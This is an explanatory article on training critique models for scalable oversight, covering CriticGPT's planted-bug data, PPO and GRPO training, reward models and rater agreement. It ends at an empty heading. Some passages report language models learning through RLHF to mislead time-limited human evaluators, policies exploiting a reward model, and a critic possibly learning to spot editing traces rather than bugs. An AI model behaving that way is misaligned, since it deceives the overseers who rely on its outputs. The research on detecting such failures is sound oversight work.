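# Training critique models with planted errors and reinforcement learning

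## What is a critique model, and why is it hard to train one?

A critique model, or critic, is a language model trained to read a question and an answer and write a critique describing the answer's errors. The answer usually comes from another model, the actor, which can then use the critique to revise its work. Some critics help a person judge the answer, while others run in an automatic loop with the actor.

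*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of a critique. The task is to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who does every job himself. The story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve". One answer places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and a revised answer puts the kingdom inside Minecraft.

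People who rate model answers need this sort of help because their ratings steer training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If raters miss an error, the answer gets the same reward as a correct one, so training can push a model towards errors that are hard to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two small models with 7 billion parameters each. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one question-answering set-up, and by 18 percentage points in programming. Some of the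 faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote for them. More time would presumably have helped, but ordinary rating work has time limits too.

AI can already beat typical human raters at some of this checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of raters 80.6%, and an AI rater with a search engine 87.7%. People relied too much on the AI rater when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only the evidence it had found. A critique is closer to an explanation than to raw evidence, so a critic that reports errors that are not in the answer (hallucinated problems) could leave a rater worse off than having no critic.

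### Telling that an answer is bad, and saying why

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates two abilities that a good critic needs: discrimination, which is telling a correct answer from an incorrect one, and helpfulness, which is giving feedback that lets the actor correct a wrong answer.

A critic can be good at telling right answers from wrong ones without being good at suggesting fixes, and vice versa. Suppose a critic outputs only "right" or "wrong" and is always correct. Its discrimination is perfect, but when an answer is wrong, the actor learns only that it should change something. (That is enough on a true-or-false question.) Now suppose a critic writes a perceptive suggestion for changing every answer, including the correct ones. It would help the actor fix many errors but would also lead it to abandon correct answers.

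Some arithmetic shows how much the second fault can cost. Say the actor is right on a share *a* of questions, and that revision repairs a share *q* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *p* of the right ones. Accuracy after revision is then

a × (1 − p) + (1 − a) × q.

With a = 0.80, q = 0.50 and p = 0.15, that comes to 0.68 + 0.10 = 0.78. Accuracy falls by two points even though the critic helps fix half of the errors, because there were four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix. This ratio grows as the actor improves, so discrimination matters more for better actors.

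*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between the two abilities in image correction, where a vision-language model criticises a generated picture and an editing model carries out its instruction. The off-the-shelf critic left 89% of the correct pictures unchanged, but it named the right error and object in only 39% of the faulty ones. For comparison, the editor was also given a fixed instruction that quoted the original prompt and asked it to satisfy that prompt. The fixed instruction repaired slightly more pictures than the critic (246 against 226) but broke many more correct ones (63 against 23). The critic's overall advantage seems to have come from leaving correct pictures alone, and it was not statistically significant.

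Text critics can also do net harm. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned one critic on example critiques, and it gave the right verdict on 62% of answers to AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. When the actor revised its answers in response to the critiques, its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.5%.

A critique's helpfulness also depends on whether the model receiving it uses it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares two arrangements in which models solve mathematics problems and review each other's work. In one replication, the reviewer with the higher precision (0.88 against 0.72) had its useful critiques taken up only 9% of the time, compared with 74% for the other reviewer, and repairs followed uptake rather than precision. Training a critic for discrimination or helpfulness alone also doesn't reliably improve the other ability. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which studies critics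 of web pages, rewarding discrimination alone worked better on one benchmark and rewarding helpfulness alone worked better on another. Rewarding both worked better than rewarding either alone.

### Critics that imitate people

Most later work builds on that of Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained critics by imitation, teaching a model to predict critiques that people had written. The critiques were of topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Paid labelers wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 short stories, encyclopaedia entries and web articles.

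The labelers then provided demonstrations for several related tasks, and a single model learned all of them. Given an answer, the model judged whether it contained any flaw (a yes-or-no task called discrimination) and wrote a critique. Given a critique, it judged whether the critique was valid and helpful, and rewrote the answer accordingly. The summarisation training set contained 15,277 critiques and 41,724 judgements of whether a critique was helpful. The labelers worked in rounds so that they mostly criticised answers from the current model.

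To test whether the critiques helped, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half the time the labelers worked alone. Otherwise they saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from labelers trying to write good ones, and from labelers who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect.

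Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, where the errors were natural, they found flaws in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating dropped from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, typically omissions, but labelers also found more major ones.

More critiques could mean more mistakes, because a labeler who sees eight plausible complaints may accept some that are false. The misleading summaries made it possible to check for this, since the person who wrote each one knew exactly what flaw they had put in. A description of a known error like this is called a reference error, and anyone can check a critique against it. Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without (each ±5 points). The writers of the misleading summaries also judged all the other critiques, and considered 71% of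 those written with help valid, compared with 73% of those written without, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

This is decent evidence that a critic can help people, though Saunders and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Summaries are not hard to judge, and labelers needed ten minutes at most. The task has no firm ground truth, and two labelers comparing the same critiques agreed only about 75% of the time. The model's critiques were also still clearly less helpful than those written by people. Bigger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise those answers grew faster, which looked promising for later, larger models.

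### Flaws that a model registers but does not state

Saunders and colleagues used the same model to judge answers and to criticise them, so they could test whether its critiques contained all the information in its judgements. They drew two answers to the same question and picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgement of each answer, taken as a probability. In the second, a person checked the model's critique of each answer, and the answer with the less serious valid flaw was picked. If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model has some information about quality that is missing from its critiques.

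Choosing by the judgement gave better summaries than choosing by the critiques, and the gap did not shrink as models grew. Results were mixed on artificial tasks with exact solutions. The judgement worked better for finding solutions to logical formulas, while the critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension.

The true gap on summaries may be wider than the measured one, because a person (or, in the artificial tasks, a program) threw out false critiques, and the bare judgement had no such check. On the other hand, a model can judge an answer poor for reasons that are not flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a careless labeler by writing style, in which case it has found no flaw for a critique to state.

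Newer evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false arithmetic such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working and let the model continue. On grade-school problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct final answer 55% to 78% of the time even though the error remained in the working and had made its conclusion wrong. They openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. Phan and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal activations associated with these silent recoveries, and strengthening it made the models better at spotting mistakes. So the models had information about the error, and it affected their answers. Silent recovery may be partly specific to inserted errors, however. When the smallest of the three models made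 its own mistakes on the same kind of problem, it recovered the correct final answer only about one time in nine.

### Why imitation runs out

A critic trained by imitation needs examples from people who can already find the flaws. Saunders and colleagues noted that their model was unlikely to output a critique that no labeler would have written, and labelers working alone missed the intended flaw in a misleading summary nearly three times out of four. Critics are most useful on the tasks where people do worst, so good examples are hard to get where they are most needed. Writing critiques is also slow. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI later paid programmers to review code for CriticGPT, a critic for programs, they took a median of about fifty minutes per critique.

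The way out rests on the idea that checking a critique is easier than writing one. A programmer who would never have noticed that line 40 divides by zero can confirm it in seconds once somebody points to it. This does not hold for every subject (a critique of an economic forecast may be as hard to judge as the forecast), but where it does, training can do without example critiques and use a score instead. Four sources of such a score have replaced imitation:

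- A planted error is a mistake that someone puts into an answer on purpose, so that a critique can earn credit for naming it.
- In a human comparison, people read several critiques of the same answer and say which is better.
- A correction reward pays the critic when the actor's revised answer turns out correct, as in CTRL, a method for code.
- A verdict reward pays the critic for judging the original answer rightly, whatever the actor does next.

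### Learning from a score

These methods need reinforcement learning because a score doesn't specify which words the critic should write. The model being trained is called the policy. For any question and answer, it assigns a probability to every possible critique. Training samples a critique from the policy, obtains a number called the reward for it, and adjusts the model to make critiques with high rewards more likely. Sometimes a program can compute the reward, for instance by running unit tests on the revised code. Otherwise, the reward has to reflect human judgment, but people are too slow to score every sample. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output people would rate higher.

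The size of each adjustment depends on the advantage, which is how much better the critique did than expected. Adjusting too far on one batch of samples can wreck a policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, guards against this. For each sampled word (strictly, each token) it computes the ratio *r* of the word's new probability to its probability when the sample was drawn, and it maximises

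min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where A is the advantage and "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a word with a positive advantage earns nothing further once it is 20% more likely than before, and a word with a negative advantage earns nothing further once it is 20% less likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39.

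PPO gets its expected score from a value model, another network that is typically about as large as the policy. Textbooks often call this network a "critic", but it is not a critique model, because it outputs a number rather than text.

Clipping limits each step but not the distance a policy can travel over thousands of steps. That distance matters because a reward model is only a fitted approximation, and a policy that maximises its output may end up with strange text that scores well and that no person would like. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

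reward − β × log( probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model ).

The average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is why the term is often called a "KL penalty". If β is 0.1, a critique that has become ten times as likely as at the start loses 0.23 from its reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it at every token. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many current implementations for reasoning tasks set β to zero, which removes the penalty. This is less risky when the reward comes from an exact answer check than when it comes from a reward model.

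Many newer critics use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It keeps PPO's clipping and drops the value model. To learn what score to expect, it samples a group of outputs for the same input and takes their average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose a critic writes four critiques of one faulty program. One names the bug and earns 1, and the other three miss it and earn 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average 0.1875, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 ÷ 0.43, about −0.58. Every word of the successful critique becomes more likely, including any words that had nothing to do with finding the bug. (This divides by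 the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Software that divides by one less would give +1.5 and −0.5.)

A successful critique gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer in its group. If two of the four critiques had named the bug, each would have had an advantage of only +1. In a group of 64, the size DeepSeekMath used, a single success would get about +7.9.

If all four critiques name the bug, the mean is 1 and every reward equals it, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all four miss it. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a common drawback of GRPO on tasks that are too easy or too hard, where the model uses computing time on the whole group but learns nothing from the rewards. A critic therefore learns only from errors that it sometimes catches and sometimes misses, and whoever supplies the errors has to keep them at that level of difficulty as the critic improves.

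## How do people plant known errors in a model's answer?

One way to get errors of a suitable difficulty is to pay people to insert them into a model's answers and record what each error is. This is called tampering, and OpenAI used it to produce more than half of the training examples for CriticGPT.

Planting errors started as a way to measure progress. Jan Leike managed the team that built CriticGPT. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) explained that a good test of AI assistance needs a real-world task that is too hard for people to judge unaided. Somebody also has to know the right verdict, and it is unclear who could if people can't judge the answer. Leike credited a colleague with the solution, which is to take a real answer and damage it. Nobody needs to know how good the original was, because the damaged version is almost certainly worse and the person who damaged it knows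 where the damage is.

The misleading summaries in the study by Saunders and colleagues were a precursor to tampering, but people wrote them from scratch. Tampering leaves most of the model's answer unchanged.

### One bug from start to finish

McAleese and colleagues describe a procedure with five steps:

1. The team picks a question and answer from the data used to train ChatGPT. A response qualifies if at least half of its lines are Python, and the team keeps only the largest block of code.
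2. A contractor edits the code to introduce a subtle bug.
3. The contractor describes the bug as if they had just caught it while reviewing somebody else's code. This description is the reference error.
4. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times. If at least one of the three critiques misses the bug, it is hard enough. Otherwise the contractor tries a trickier one.
5. The same contractor then compares several critiques of the altered code, with the reference error in view.

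In the paper's example, a user wants a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. ChatGPT correctly answers `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and the contractor changes it to `[[]] * n`.

The two look equivalent, and with n = 3 both print as `[[], [], []]`. But the original creates three separate empty lists, and the altered version creates one and refers to it three times. The difference appears only when a program uses the result. Adding 5 to the first inner list gives `[[5], [], []]` in the original and `[[5], [5], [5]]` in the altered version. A test that checks only the number of lists, or that they start out empty, would pass both.

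The contractor describes the bug as several references to the same list, so that a change to one changes them all. One of the critiques in the illustration is instead that the function's name is not very descriptive. That may be fair, but anyone who has read the contractor's description can see that this critique misses the bug.

The illustration also contains a function called `reverse_list` that returns `input_list[:-1:]`, which in Python drops the last item without changing the order. This is presumably a slip for `[::-1]`, but it shows that an answer can contain unrecorded errors besides the planted one. That is a weakness of the procedure, because a critique that points out such an error deserves credit, and the reference error doesn't help decide whether to give it.

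### Why plant errors at all?

It would be simpler to skip the tampering and have contractors compare critiques of ordinary answers. McAleese and colleagues list four problems with that:

- Raters respond to style, so a critic can win comparisons because its critiques read well, and its win rate then overstates how good it is.
- Raters may be unable to check a critique that makes an obscure claim.
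- Raters may not notice an important bug that the critiques have missed.
- Many answers contain no severe bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little.

Planting a bug deals with the last two problems almost automatically, because every altered answer has a bug worth finding and the rater knows what it is. Planting also reduces the influence of style, because the rater has at least one fact to judge by. However, a rater can still prefer the better-written of two critiques that both name the bug.

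Tampering helps much less with obscure claims. The reference error shows whether a critique found the planted bug, but not whether its other complaints are true. Contractors still had to judge for themselves whether a critique included a hallucinated problem, and they agreed with each other less on that than on whether it had named the planted bug. Tampering therefore measures false alarms much less reliably than missed errors.

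The team also collected comparisons on unmodified code. Raters agreed less on these comparisons, and critics trained only on them did far worse, even at finding natural bugs.

Known errors could also come from two other sources. One is the collections of bugs that programmers have already compiled, but the code around those bugs does not resemble what a language model writes. The other is a model's natural errors, which somebody has to find first. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) describes how to make finding them practical by designing tasks that models often get wrong but people can check objectively. This works well for building a test, but the examples are awkward for training a critic because they come from tasks where people need a critic least.

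### The rule that a critic must miss the bug

Without the check in step 4, contractors could plant bugs that every critic already catches, such as a misspelt variable name, and the critic would learn nothing from them.

The rule is fairly lenient, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a critic catches a certain bug with probability *c* each time it reads the code, and the three readings are independent. The bug passes the check unless the critic catches it all three times, so the chance of passing is

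1 − c³.

The rule mainly removes bugs that the critic nearly always finds. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time. The pass rate falls to 49% at a catch rate of 80%, and to 14% at 95%. The rule therefore keeps many bugs that the critic finds on some attempts and misses on others, which are the useful ones for reinforcement learning. It also keeps every bug that the critic never finds. This matters less because contractors compared three critiques from models with one made from their own description, and at least that one named the bug.

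McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule, and they don't report how many bugs satisfied it. They say that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the critics to find.

A bug that fools one version of a critic may be easy for the next, so the team replaced the opposing critic twice during collection. Contractors wrote many of the bugs to fool ChatGPT and many others to fool an early version of CriticGPT. The bugs therefore reflect those models' weaknesses and what the contractors thought to try. This makes them useful for training later models, but unrepresentative of coding errors in general.

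### Could a critic detect the editing instead of the bug?

A person who plants a bug in a model's code may leave traces, such as a comment that no longer matches the line below it or a change of style halfway through a function. A critic could learn to look for these traces and criticise the code next to them, which would let it do very well on planted bugs while learning little about programming.

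An audience member at Leike's 2023 talk pointed out that an edit might change the statistics of a text, so that a model could detect the edit whether or not it introduced a flaw. Leike accepted the point and said it was an open question how much this would matter in practice. A year later, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) still described a natural distribution of planted errors as hard to achieve.

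McAleese and colleagues tested for traces of tampering by training classifiers. Each classifier was a language model trained on pairs of good and bad code to estimate the probability that a piece of code was good. Half the test programs had been tampered with, so guessing would score 50%. To help the classifiers succeed, the team added good and bad code from other sources and adjusted the mixture until it worked best on this task.

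Small classifiers struggled to detect the tampering, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size. This suggests that the tampering left no obvious traces, since a small model should have found them. The result is less informative about subtle traces, because a large classifier may succeed by noticing a faint change of style rather than by understanding the bug, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Adding programs with harmless edits would help to separate these explanations, since a classifier that flags them is probably reacting to the editing rather than to bugs.

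Some further evidence suggests that critics did not rely on the same cues as the classifiers. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critiques often named bugs that the yes-or-no judgement had missed, whereas Saunders and colleagues found that, on summaries, a model's yes-or-no judgement contained information that its critiques left out. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to extract all the information a model has about a piece of code.

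### How much data, and how much work?

McAleese and colleagues do not state how many bugs contractors planted, but they give the total and average lengths of the texts in tokens (words or pieces of words), and dividing the total by the average gives an estimate. For the tampered questions, 798,900 ÷ 109.58 is about 7,290. For the contractors' own critiques, 916,000 ÷ 125.89 is about 7,280. The two results are close enough to suggest that the method works.

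| | Tampered | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Question tokens, total | 798,900 | 528,000 |
| Question tokens, average | 109.58 | 92.45 |
| Examples (derived) | about 7,290 | about 5,710 |
| Model critiques (derived) | about 21,900 | about 23,100 |
| Model critiques per example (derived) | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The last row fits the procedure, in which contractors saw four critiques at a time and wrote one of them themselves if the code had been tampered with. The paper describes the "large majority" of the training data as tampered, but in these figures tampered code makes up 56% of the examples and receives slightly under half of the model critiques. Perhaps the authors counted in some other way.

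About 13,000 examples is a small dataset for language-model training, but people had to work through each one, and collection took several months. The contractors came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They had to explain their ratings in writing, and a more experienced reviewer rechecked a random selection of their tasks (14% for the median contractor).

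The paper reports a median of fifty minutes for a written review, but not how long it took to plant a bug. At that rate, reviewing 7,290 programs would have taken roughly 6,100 hours. Planting a bug is probably quicker, since the contractor chooses where to put it and doesn't have to search. But contractors had to start again if their bug failed the check, and they also had to compare the critiques afterwards.

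Published costs for similar work are scarce. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can find the faulty steps in mathematical proofs, took over 500 hours of human annotation. It has 200 proofs, written by leading models for olympiad-level and Putnam competition problems, according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026). That averages more than two and a half hours per proof. The annotators for *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), who judged explanations and identified fallacies, earned £22.59 an hour. At that rate, each *Hard2Verify* proof would cost at least £56 to annotate, and people who can check olympiad proofs can presumably charge more. These annotators were looking for natural errors, so the figures indicate what planting may save rather than the price of a planted error.

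### Known errors outside programming

OpenAI did not release the CriticGPT data because it came from the data behind the production version of ChatGPT, so researchers elsewhere need other sources of recorded errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) published *FindTheFlaws*, five datasets of long solutions, both correct and flawed, in which experts have checked the errors. They say few such datasets exist because accurately labeling errors in long reasoning is expensive and slow.

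| Dataset | Where the solutions and errors come from | Usable items |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | Models' natural errors, which clinicians described | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | Experts wrote flawed solutions | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics) | Models wrote correct and flawed solutions | 190 |
| Python650 (programming) | Models argued for and against a program, and experts assessed the arguments | 1,266 |
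| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | Models wrote solutions, and experts assessed each sentence | 372 |

That makes 2,432 usable items, a third as many as the tampered programs in the CriticGPT data. Unlike that data, *FindTheFlaws* is meant for testing whether critics and other forms of oversight find the actual error, so its variety matters more than its size. Some of the work was wasted, since experts did not mark 97 of the 319 medical items or 72 of the 192 Lojban items as reliable.

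Some results from Recchia and colleagues indicate how well a recorded error works as a standard. They gave OpenAI's model o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's record in 78.5% of cases on the science questions and 90.5% on the mathematics questions, as judged by another language model. Some of the mismatches will be mistakes by o3, but Recchia and colleagues also see ambiguity about where an error is.

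This problem should be smaller for tampered code, because the contractor changes a specific part of a program and describes the change. The error in a flawed scientific argument is harder to locate. A bad assumption in the second step may have no visible effect until the fifth, and a critique could reasonably name either step.

People found it even harder to agree on natural errors. On the medical solutions, a single clinician identified the recorded error only 34% of the time, compared with 80% for the best of the models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. This shows how much the record depends on who writes it, but not that the record was wrong, since it came from several clinicians.

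### What tampering can't easily reach

The altered programs were short, averaging 396 tokens, or a few dozen lines, and 95% had no more than 660. None involved several files or required a critic to navigate a larger project. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a public summary of the work, acknowledges that supervising agents on long and complex tasks will need other methods.

Longer work makes every part of the procedure harder. To plant a believable error in the record of an agent that has taken a hundred steps, a person has to understand what the agent was doing and make sure the later steps still make sense. Even checking errors that somebody else has pointed out is laborious in runs this long. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset about judging agents, looked only at runs in which an automatic judge had already flagged an error, because going through the others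 would have meant doing the whole evaluation themselves. They therefore never saw the errors in unflagged runs. Planted errors avoid this problem because they are recorded before any judge reads the run.

Each planted bug was also confined to one place in the code, because contractors made it by changing a line or two. The bug descriptions averaged only 126 tokens. Some of the worst mistakes in real programs are spread out. Two parts of a program may each be reasonable but make different assumptions about the same data, or the whole design may be wrong for its purpose. To plant a mistake like that, a contractor would have to rewrite much of the program, and might struggle to describe the mistake in a few sentences. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate such bugs.

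Planting bugs gets harder as the critic improves, because people have to find ones that it misses. They have an advantage, since hiding a bug is easier than finding one, and contractors could plant bugs that other contractors mostly failed to catch. But by the same formula, if a critic has an 80% chance of catching each bug a contractor can think of, the contractor needs about two attempts for each bug that passes the check. At 95% it takes seven attempts, and at 99% about 34. A team can relax the rule, but then it collects bugs that teach the critic little. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs instead.

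## What does a critic learn from people's comparisons of critiques?

A critic trained on comparisons learns to write critiques that people rate highly, so its quality depends on how well those people can tell a good critique from a bad one. In the CriticGPT project, the contractor who had planted a bug compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one they had written themselves. OpenAI explains that the same person did both jobs because they could easily tell whether a critique had caught their bug.

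The contractor scored every critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

| Question | A score of 1 | A score of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the planted bug? | Definitely not | Definitely |
| Does it cover all the clear and severe problems? | Some are missing | All are there |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a hallucinated problem? | No | Yes |
| Is it concise? | Very wordy | Very concise |
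| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

McAleese and colleagues asked separate questions because a critique can be good in one way and bad in another. For example, one critique might correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another raises two minor quibbles that are both true. The first is probably more useful, even though only the second is free of mistakes. For the overall score, they told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, complete and concise and that avoided nitpicks.

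One contractor may give a critique 5 where another would give it 3, so the team compared scores only within a set of four critiques. Within a set, a critique that scores 2 for completeness beats one that scores 1, even though both scores are poor. Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally rated a model's critique above their own.

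### From rankings to a trained critic

The reward model learns to predict only the overall ranking, so a critique earns no separate reward for naming the planted bug. A critique that names the bug scores well because contractors who know about the bug will usually rank that critique higher.

In the standard RLHF method, the reward model gives each critique a score *s*, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer critique A to critique B:

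1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. If critique A scores 2 and critique B scores 1, the predicted probability that the contractor prefers A is 73%. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the contractor preferred A and 1.31 if the contractor preferred B. Each set of four critiques contains six pairs, so the earlier estimates of 7,290 tampered programs and 5,710 unmodified ones give about 78,000 pairs, less any ties. The team also added as much of ChatGPT's comparison data as its computing budget allowed.

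PPO then trains the critic on questions and programs from the same dataset. The reward model scores the critiques, so no contractors take part at this stage. It doesn't need a reference error, so the team could later use it on code with no recorded bugs. The critic and the reward model started from the same checkpoint as the ChatGPT models in the study, and the critic's fine-tuning used less compute than ChatGPT's.

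### Why a reference error gives better labels

McAleese and colleagues checked how often two contractors agreed about the same critiques. The contractors agreed most often on whether a critique named the reference error, and less often on questions such as whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the program was an ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answer. They agreed significantly more when the program had a planted bug and came with a description of the bug.

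The agreement rates appear only in a chart, but some made-up numbers can show why agreement matters. Suppose each rater independently picks the better critique with probability *r*. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

r² + (1 − r)².

If two raters agree 90% of the time, each is right about 95% of the time. If they agree 60% of the time, each is right only about 72% of the time, and a majority vote of about eleven such raters is needed to match one rater who is right 95% of the time. A reference error could therefore save a lot of labeling.

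Planted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones, which may partly explain why contractors agreed more about them. A better test would have people rate the same critiques with and without a reference.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small test like this with models as the raters. They marked 49 critiques, each comparing two answers to a question, as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched those marks 73% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 92% of the time when it compared their main arguments with those in a human critique of the same answers. GPT-5 mini improved more, from 49% to 86%.

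Expertise doesn't remove the need for a reference. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged 908 comments from human and AI reviews of research papers. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a comment was correct, which sounds high. But most comments were correct, so two raters who usually answered "correct" would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

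kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The kappa here was only 0.28, which implies chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. The scientists agreed 59.9% of the time on how significant a comment was.

### What happened without the planted bugs

The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The result on natural bugs is more surprising, because unmodified code should resemble that test more closely than tampered code does.

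GPT-4 did the scoring in this experiment, using the questions that contractors normally answered, and the team didn't follow up with human ratings. They described the gap as severe, and GPT-4's scoring would have to be very biased to produce a severe gap by itself. But they gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The team suspected that lower agreement between raters had produced a worse reward model and therefore a worse critic. They did not test this, and there are other plausible explanations. Many unmodified programs have no severe bug, so a critic trained on them gets less practice at finding one. These comparisons also lacked the contractor's own critique, which, for tampered programs, gave the reward model an example that definitely named a real bug. Leaving out the tampered programs also removes more than half of the critique data, unless the team replaced it. Using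 tampered programs but hiding the bug descriptions from the raters could separate the first two of these alternatives from the team's explanation.

Another comparison suggests that the data as a whole is useful. The production version of ChatGPT had much more training than CriticGPT, so the team trained a third model on ordinary ChatGPT data, with an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT caught more of the natural bugs than this model and made fewer spurious complaints.

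### How good was CriticGPT?

The team tested its critics on two sets of programs, one with planted bugs and one with natural bugs from ChatGPT's answers that an earlier rater had noticed and described. Contractors compared critiques by CriticGPT, by ChatGPT with a suitable prompt, and by other contractors. Nobody rated their own work.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first | 69% interval |
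|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as the more common 95% interval. For the first row, the 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 67%, which is still clearly above 50%. On planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

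Despite these results, McAleese and colleagues think that some people could surely beat CriticGPT, and they give three reasons why the contractors did worse. The main one is that the contractors made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the planted bugs were hard to find.

Training also helped more than a moderate increase in model size would have. The team trained critics of many sizes, the largest with as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and measured how often they missed a planted bug. Extrapolating roughly beyond their largest model, they estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pretraining compute to miss as few bugs as CriticGPT. The estimate applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on.

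CriticGPT had some success outside programming too. The team ran it on many ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

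The two percentages cover different groups, so they don't show that the critic made people four times better at finding errors. The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. If the critic flagged a share *f* of all the answers, it led to downgrades on 0.24 × *f* of them, which is more than 6% only if *f* is over a quarter. McAleese and colleagues don't report *f*. Some of the downgrades may also have been mistakes, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing a hallucinated problem. The experiment does show that the critic could direct people to many errors that the original raters had missed.

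In a test on competition programming, critiques didn't significantly help contractors pick the correct solution. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose and couldn't run any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect an imbalance in computing effort, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard enough but generated only one critique per solution. The critic was also an early version that didn't use the search procedure the finished CriticGPT relied on.

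This failure deserves some weight because the experiment directly measured whether people made better judgements. Most of the other results are bug counts or preferences between critiques, and they rest on the assumption that catching more bugs will lead to better training data and eventually to better models. The team wanted to compare models trained with and without critic-assisted ratings, but that was too expensive.

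### Searching for longer critiques

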